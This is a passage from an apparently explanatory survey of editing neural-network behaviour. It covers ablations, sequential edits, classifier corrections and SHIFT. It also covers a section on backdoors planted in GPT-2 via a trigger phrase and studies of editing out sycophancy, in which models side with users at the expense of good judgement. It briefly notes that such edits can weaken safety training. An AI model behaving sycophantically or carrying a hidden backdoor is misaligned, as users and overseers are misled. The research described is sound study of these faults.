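| Filter on the input | 79 | 1.00 | – | 0 |
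| Fine-tuning | 79 | 0.90 | 5.0 | 63,240 |
| Removing three directions | 78 | 0.78 | 1.1 | 1,533 |
| Weight edit by Opus 5.5 | 79 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 10,122 |

All the repairs did about equally well on the original fault and differ only in the other columns. Like 7.6 in the rounding example, the response to real changes matters because a model that ignored most particles would also pass the photon test. Removing three directions was the smallest edit but weakened this response the most. Fine-tuning left about half of the fault in the new mass predictor, which suggests that it fixed the classifier's answers more thoroughly than the representation behind them.

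Opus 5.5's edit had the best overall results and changed about a sixth as many parameters as fine-tuning. But across runs with the same instructions, its best edit changed anywhere from 142 to 10,267 parameters, and the remaining error varied by up to a factor of three. Opus also had access to the original model's predictions on inputs from which the filter had removed the faint particles. Without those predictions, the median remaining error rose from 12% to 33%. The filter alone is a simpler alternative that matched the edit without changing any weights. The edit would mainly help someone who wants to share a model that works without the filter.

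### Why ablations can mislead

Many components serve several functions, so removing a neuron may stop a model from rounding halves only because that neuron helps it read decimals. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues found single neurons that carried up to 12% of the unwanted response to faint particles. Any of these neurons that responded to most of the faint particles also responded to ordinary ones.

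Weights can also have two uses by design. The Qwen model in *Scalpel and Brush* uses one matrix both to process input tokens and to choose output tokens. When the agent changed the row for "disgust" to improve that label, it also changed how the model processed the word "disgust" in its instructions.

The opposite problem is that removing an important component may have little effect, because other components compensate. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues removed attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter model while it recalled facts. A later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, and late MLPs that normally suppress the most likely answer suppressed it less. In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the drop in the answer's logit.

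Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, looked for the components that compensate when others are removed. They studied how the smallest GPT-2 identifies Mary as the person John gives a drink to. Removing the three attention heads that mainly supply her name changed its lead over "John" by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads compensated. To find such backups, the researchers removed each remaining head twice, once with the main heads in place and once without them. Removing a backup has a larger effect when the main heads are missing. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model.

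Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that apparent repair often happens without a backup switching on. Suppose one component adds 10 to the right answer's score and another always subtracts 70% of that signal, leaving 3. Deleting the first component removes both effects, so the score falls by 3 instead of 10. The score would also fall by 3 if nothing were subtracted and a backup supplied 7 after the deletion.

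Halving the main signal, from 10 to 5, can distinguish a subtraction that shrinks with the signal from a backup that switches on only when the signal is completely gone. The subtraction would fall from 7 to 3.5, so the total would drop from 3 to 1.5, a loss of 1.5. With the backup, the loss would be 5 because the backup would still be off. In four models, Ahmad and colleagues found that 68 of 81 neurons and other directions responded roughly in proportion to the main signal, and 52 of those 68 opposed it. They had selected these directions for their links to words such as "true" and "false", so the result may not hold for all compensation.

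A model could still round 2.5 to 3 after losing a component that normally matters for rounding, if backup components take over. Testing partial removals, and removing likely backups as well, would show more clearly what the component does.

### Many edits to one model

An edit that is safe by itself can still contribute to damage when more edits follow. *ManiEdit* (2026) reports that two earlier methods left Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with scores near zero on three basic language tests after 100 successive edits. Changing how a model rounds halves would also take 100 edits if each half from 0.5 to 99.5 were edited separately.

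Code models can fail just as badly. *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (2025) describes successive edits meant to make models use updated programming interfaces. After edits with ROME, MEMIT and two other methods, the models usually solved none of the test problems within five attempts, and one model's output broke down into "defdefdef". With GRACE, which looks up stored activations, the models still solved 52% to 58% of the problems.

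The damage seems to come from changes that accumulate in the weights. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) found that general language ability declined as the overall size of the edited matrices drifted. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) link the decline to the directions that a weight matrix amplifies most. General abilities depend heavily on these directions, which repeated edits gradually disrupt. Protecting these directions preserved much more of the models' ability after up to 20,000 edits.

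How many edits a model can take is still unclear. *HiEdit* (2026) found that older methods declined sharply after 5,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, much later than the failure at 100 edits. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) reports that its method, MOSE, preserves general abilities, but in *ManiEdit*'s tests MOSE's performance fell to near zero by 500 edits. Both results may be right, since the tests used different models and kinds of edits. A safe number of edits for one model and method is therefore a poor guide to another, and the rounding tests would need repeating after each later edit.

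## Can rule editing correct unwanted behaviour?

Correcting a fault is harder than changing a known rule, such as how a model rounds halves, because someone first has to work out what rule the model is following. *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing* (Kim and Do, 2025) describes image classifiers that mislabel buses on snowy roads as snowploughs. Classifiers see few training photos of ordinary vehicles in snow, so they often learn that any vehicle in snow is a snowplough. A good correction would apply to every vehicle on a snowy road without changing how the model labels photos of skiers.

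### Treating snow as road

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, made such a correction in VGG16, a network that sorts photos into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. They needed one pair of pictures:

1. Take a photo of a police van and mark the road in it.
2. Make a copy in which a snow texture covers the road.
3. Choose a layer of the network. Record the vectors that enter it from the snowy copy and the vectors that leave it for the original photo.
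4. Change the layer's weights so that the snowy inputs produce the original outputs. The change is a rank-one edit of the same form as ROME's.

After the edit, when a picture shows snow, later layers receive roughly what they would receive if it showed a road. Like most of the grammar edits, this changes an input to the model's rule for recognising vehicles but not the rule itself.

The test used real photos of several kinds of vehicle in snow. The edit reduced errors on several of these kinds, although its only example was a police van on artificial snow. Fine-tuning on the same example did not help. To look for side effects, Santurkar and colleagues checked the 246 ImageNet test images that contain snow. Accuracy on these fell from 92.3% to 91.1%, or three more mistakes.

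The same method also corrected errors in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Attaching a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it to a household object made CLIP call the object an iPod. An edit that mapped the written word to a blank area, again from a single example, corrected every such error in the test. Fine-tuning several layers also corrected many of them, but some fine-tuned models then linked the written word to whatever object was in the training picture, and some became worse at recognising real iPods.

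A larger experiment compared editing with fine-tuning on many artificial changes, such as giving vehicles wooden wheels. With three examples from one class, such as cars, editing often reduced errors on other classes by more than 20 percentage points. Fine-tuning corrected errors on the class in the examples but usually caused more errors than it fixed on the others, apparently because it taught the network about cars rather than about wheels, as the edit did.

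The claim that this takes "virtually no" new data is slightly overstated. Santurkar and colleagues chose the layer and other settings using 30% of the altered images, including images from classes the edit had not used, and reused settings from this study for the snow and iPod edits. They chose the settings for fine-tuning the same way, so the comparison is fair, but someone with one picture and no such study would have to guess the settings.

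### Editing with class averages

Kim and Do's method replaces the marked-up picture with averages. A *class vector* is the average final representation of a class in the trained network, minus its average in the same network before that training:

$$\kappa_c = \text{mean}_{x \in c}\, f_{\text{after}}(x) - \text{mean}_{x \in c}\, f_{\text{before}}(x).$$

Researchers can correct for snow by taking the class vector for snowy pictures of an object, subtracting the one for ordinary pictures, and removing the difference from the network's representation. For example, if the two class vectors are (2, 4) and (2, 1), the difference is (0, 3), so a snowy picture at (5, 4) moves to (5, 1).

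This can be an activation edit, which applies only when the input is similar enough to the target class. Kim and Do also train a few weights to have the same effect. For some tasks, this training takes under 1.5 seconds and needs only one example. The table shows accuracy in percent for three sizes of CLIP's image network. "Matching", which Kim and Do credit to Santurkar and colleagues, trains the network to give each altered picture the representation of the correct object.

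| Method | Snow, B/32 | Snow, B/16 | Snow, L/14 | Misleading text, B/32 | Misleading text, B/16 | Misleading text, L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 55.2 | 60.2 | 76.7 | 48.9 | 38.9 |
| Retraining | 55.8 | 55.8 | 75.3 | 66.7 | 80.0 | 98.8 |
| Matching | 73.9 | 72.0 | 74.6 | 91.1 | 97.7 | 87.8 |
| Class vector, activation edit | 72.2 | 69.7 | 71.3 | 98.9 | 88.9 | 93.3 |
| Class vector, weight edit | 76.2 | 72.7 | 78.3 | 99.0 | 98.9 | 93.3 |

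In the snow test, the weight edit beats matching by only 0.7 to 3.7 points. The test has seven classes with 20 images each, and accuracy varies by around 20 points between classes, so this is weak evidence that class vectors are more accurate. Their advantage over retraining is usually much larger, but it depends on having little data. Retraining caught up once it could use more than about 35% of the available images, and on misleading text it was already the best method for the largest network. The main benefit of class vectors is that they make editing faster and easier to adjust, since one number sets the strength of the edit.

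### Removing what a person judges irrelevant

The snow edit only works if someone already suspects snow. SHIFT (Sparse Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), which Marks and colleagues introduced along with their feature circuits, needs less advance knowledge. A person looks through the features a classifier relies on and removes those unrelated to the task.

The researchers tested it on a classifier that reads short biographies and decides whether each person is a professor or a nurse. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier could label every biography correctly using gender alone. The classifier's circuit had 67 features. The researchers read the text that most activated each feature and judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promoted language associated with women. They set these 55 features to zero and, in a second version,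 also retrained the classifier on the same biased biographies.

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the test on two larger models. The table combines Marks and colleagues' results for Pythia-70M with the newer ones for Gemma 2, showing percent accuracy on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each job. The "worst group" is the one of the four combinations of job and gender on which the classifier is least accurate.

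| Model | Measure | Unedited | Features removed | Removed, then retrained | Trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | All | 61.9 | 88.5 | 93.1 | 93.0 |
| | Worst group | 24.4 | 76.0 | 89.0 | 91.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | All | 69.6 | 72.8 | 94.2 | 95.1 |
| | Worst group | 4.1 | 43.7 | 92.4 | 91.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | All | 70.8 | 77.1 | 96.0 | 95.7 |
| | Worst group | 23.4 | 67.9 | 90.3 | 90.5 |

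In Pythia-70M, removing features produced most of the improvement. In the Gemma models, it lowered the classifier's accuracy at predicting gender to 52–53%, close to guessing, but raised overall accuracy by only 3 to 6 points, probably because the classifier had relied on gender so heavily that it had hardly learned to use anything else. Retraining on the same biased biographies then succeeded because the classifier could no longer learn from the gender features. So in larger models, the edit seems to work mainly by limiting what the classifier can learn during retraining.

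Marks and colleagues say that SHIFT works even when users don't know the unintended signal in advance. That may be true, but they built the test around gender and so knew what to look for. People can also misjudge features. *FIND* (2020) describes an earlier system in which crowd workers disabled features of text classifiers. On two datasets of abusive comments, their choices increased gender bias. One annotator then disabled every feature that involved gender words, even those that also detected abuse, which came to 18 out of 30 on average. This reduced bias on nearly every measure but risked missing some abuse.

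### Backdoors

A *backdoor* is a hidden rule that makes a model behave differently when a particular trigger appears. Someone can plant one by tampering with the training data. In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) planted one in GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters, by inserting a three-word phrase into 3% of the training passages and replacing a later sentence in each with a toxic one. A separate classifier gave the model's text an average toxicity probability of 0.29 when the prompt contained the phrase and 0.03 when it did not.

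Early MLPs turned out to matter most for the backdoor. Lamparth and Reuel replaced some of them with a much simpler calculation:

$$f(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\,(a_i \cdot h)\,a_i.$$

The $a_i$ are the main directions in which the MLP's output varies, and each $\sigma_i$ is an adjustable strength. For example, with a single direction $a = (0.6, 0.8)$ and input $h = (2, 1)$, the product $a \cdot h$ is 2. The output is (1.2, 1.6) at $\sigma = 1$ and half of that at $\sigma = 0.5$. If a direction carries the backdoor, raising or lowering its $\sigma$ strengthens or weakens the backdoor.

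In a tiny model trained on lists of positive and negative words, lowering $\sigma$ to 60% of its fitted value removed the backdoor without changing how the model continued other pairs of words. But replacing an MLP with one or two directions is crude, and it raised the tiny model's prediction error from 5.46 to 5.96. The error was about 7.97 before training, so the edit undid roughly a fifth of the improvement from training.

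In GPT-2 Medium, replacing two MLPs lowered the toxicity probability with the trigger from 0.29 to 0.07. Without the trigger it was 0.01, so the backdoor was weaker but still there. As a preventive measure, freezing a single MLP while the model trained on the poisoned text worked nearly as well. It kept the probability with the trigger between 0.12 and 0.14 without increasing prediction error, and it made little difference which of four MLPs was frozen.

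Lamparth and Reuel point out that their method doesn't require anyone to know the trigger, as long as it appears somewhere in the data. However, they used prompts containing the trigger to collect activations and measure the result. A developer who doesn't know the trigger could run the same procedure but couldn't directly check whether it had removed the backdoor.

### Traits as directions

Some unwanted behaviour has no single trigger. For example, a chatbot may flatter people in many situations. *Persona vectors* represent such traits as directions in the residual stream. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an automated procedure can compute a trait's vector, as the usual difference of averages, from only a written description of the trait. Subtracting the vector while the model writes should suppress the trait, although steering works more reliably for some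 behaviours than others.

Developers can also use the vector to help prevent a trait from developing, by adding it to the model's activations during fine-tuning. Suppose the training data would push the activations by 3 along the direction for flattery. If the developers add that shift themselves, the weights don't need to change to produce it. The developers stop adding the vector when training ends, and ideally the flattery disappears too.

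Subtracting a task vector from the weights has a more lasting effect, as when Ilharco and colleagues made GPT-2 Large less toxic.

### Editing out sycophancy

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users or please them at the expense of good judgement. O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, tried to reduce it by training only about 3% of the MLP neurons in two Gemma 2 models. They trained a linear probe on sparse autoencoder features to distinguish sycophantic responses from others, used the probe's weights to choose the neurons, and froze everything else. The table gives the percentage of answers that sided with the user.

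| Subject of questions | 2B, before | 2B, after | 9B, before | 9B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-processing research | 91.3 | 50.0 | 98.6 | 83.4 |
| Philosophy | 90.4 | 50.2 | 98.7 | 60.8 |
| Politics | 50.2 | 79.6 | 74.2 | 86.1 |

Sycophancy fell on two subjects and rose on the third in both models. Even the scores near 50% are hard to interpret, because a model might score about 50% either by ignoring the user's opinion or by always picking the same option. On other tests, the trained models copied the user's position less but accepted delusional statements slightly more. O'Brien and colleagues did not test general ability, although they warn that training so few neurons can easily make a model forget other things.

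Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, ran a more thorough test with a smaller edit. They studied *factual* sycophancy, where a model gives up a right answer because the user doubts it or suggests a wrong one. They collected 512 examples of this for each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. If $\ell$ is the model's error in predicting the sycophantic answer, the score of a weight $w$ is

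$$S(w) = -w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}.$$

This score estimates how much $\ell$ would rise if $w$ were set to zero. For a weight of 0.2 and a gradient of −3, the score is 0.6, so removing the weight should make the sycophantic answer about 0.55 times as likely. The researchers excluded the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring weights, about one weight in ten million, to zero.

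The edit reduced sycophancy on questions not used to choose the weights. It also worked with new wordings and other kinds of pressure, such as a user saying how much they wanted a certain answer to be right. Scores on reading, factual knowledge and coding stayed close to the original. Steering vectors carried over to new situations less reliably. By the usual measures of generality and locality, this is one of the more successful edits to a language model's behaviour.

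But the edited models also became worse at accepting good corrections. Suppose a model says Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the prompt then quotes an authoritative textbook saying it is Canberra. An edited model would be less likely to change its answer. The usual tests of ability wouldn't detect this damage because they don't measure whether a model responds to evidence.

To see whether the two behaviours share weights, Shapira and colleagues repeated their selection of 1,000 weights using only claims from reliable sources. About a third matched the original selection, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original selection with new examples. The two behaviours therefore appear to rely on many of the same weights, but not all, so a more selective edit might still be possible.

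### Finding the right fault

On factual questions, the rule behind sycophancy looks more like "move towards what the prompt claims", with too much weight on unsupported claims, than "please the user", which is how developers often explain it. Shapira and colleagues tested two GPT-5.6 models and two Claude 5 models by telling them who would see the answer. A false claim from the user had a similar effect whether the user would see the answer or only a private grader would. The models also followed false claims from other sources, more often when the source seemed reliable. An edit aimed at approval-seeking would probably miss much of this behaviour.

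Other kinds of sycophancy may have different causes. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that factual sycophancy shares a mechanism with excessive praise for a user's work or excessive validation of a user's moral views. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) compares three kinds and reports that 26 of 96 attention heads mattered more for one of them, while none was specific to either of the others. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that probes of a Gemma 3 model found the signal in only a few heads, mostly in the middle layers. Those heads would be convenient to edit if the model uses the signal there.

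*Gotta Catch them all* also reports that removing six important heads together had much less effect than the sum of their separate effects, and concludes that the heads compensate for one another. But compensation would normally make the combined effect larger than the sum. The result fits better with heads that pass along the same signal in sequence, so that removing any one of them stops the signal.

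AI models are not yet much help in finding such faults by reading weights. In Takehi and colleagues' experiments, GPT-6 Astra failed in all four attempts to identify a sycophantic model from its weights alone. When it could also see attention patterns on texts it chose, it picked the sycophantic model in all three pairs. Maier notes that guessing would get all three right one time in eight. Even if the success wasn't luck, it came from watching the models process text, which is also how Astra found the loops in Qwen.

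### Editing, retraining or prompting?

Edits are fast, need few examples and are easy to undo. An activation edit ends when someone switches it off, and reversing Shapira and colleagues' weight edit only requires restoring the old values of 1,000 weights. Developers can also undo retraining if they keep a copy of the original model, so easy reversal matters most to someone who wants to switch a correction on for some users and off for others.

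Retraining requires less diagnosis than rule editing, because a developer can collect examples of good answers without knowing which internal rule produces the bad ones. Santurkar and colleagues describe a test that can help with diagnosis, in which they alter one part of many pictures to see what a classifier depends on. When they changed the grass, accuracy on croquet balls fell by 25%, while accuracy on collies stayed the same. However, this test only finds faults that someone thinks to look for.

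Both editing and retraining can hide an unwanted behaviour without removing its cause. The GPT-2 backdoor weakened but did not disappear, and a tester who tried the wrong phrase would have thought it was gone. Retraining CLIP on a picture with the word "iPod" sometimes replaced one false association with another. SHIFT's results suggest that combining the two can work better than editing alone, at least when a person can recognise the misleading features.

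The same techniques can also weaken a model's safety training, since they can suppress wanted behaviour as well as unwanted behaviour.

A prompt is the easiest correction to try and to remove, and it doesn't require access to the weights. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, however, prompts against sycophancy had much the same drawback as the weight edit. Both the prompts and the steering vectors made models less likely to follow reliable sources as well as users, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 for the GPT and Claude models, 0.90 for the open ones). Differences between models followed the same pattern. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, but it also adopted a reliable source's suggestion only 27% of the time, compared with 98%. Half of these suggestions were correct, so some of Opus 5's apparent resistance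 to sycophancy was a general tendency to reject suggestions, including correct ones.

The prompts in that experiment mentioned only the user. A prompt that told the model to ignore unsupported guesses but accept well-supported corrections might work better, because it would include the distinction that the edit failed to make. Retraining on examples of both could teach the same distinction. Shapira and colleagues think that separating the two behaviours will probably take targeted training, because the model's current representations mix them.
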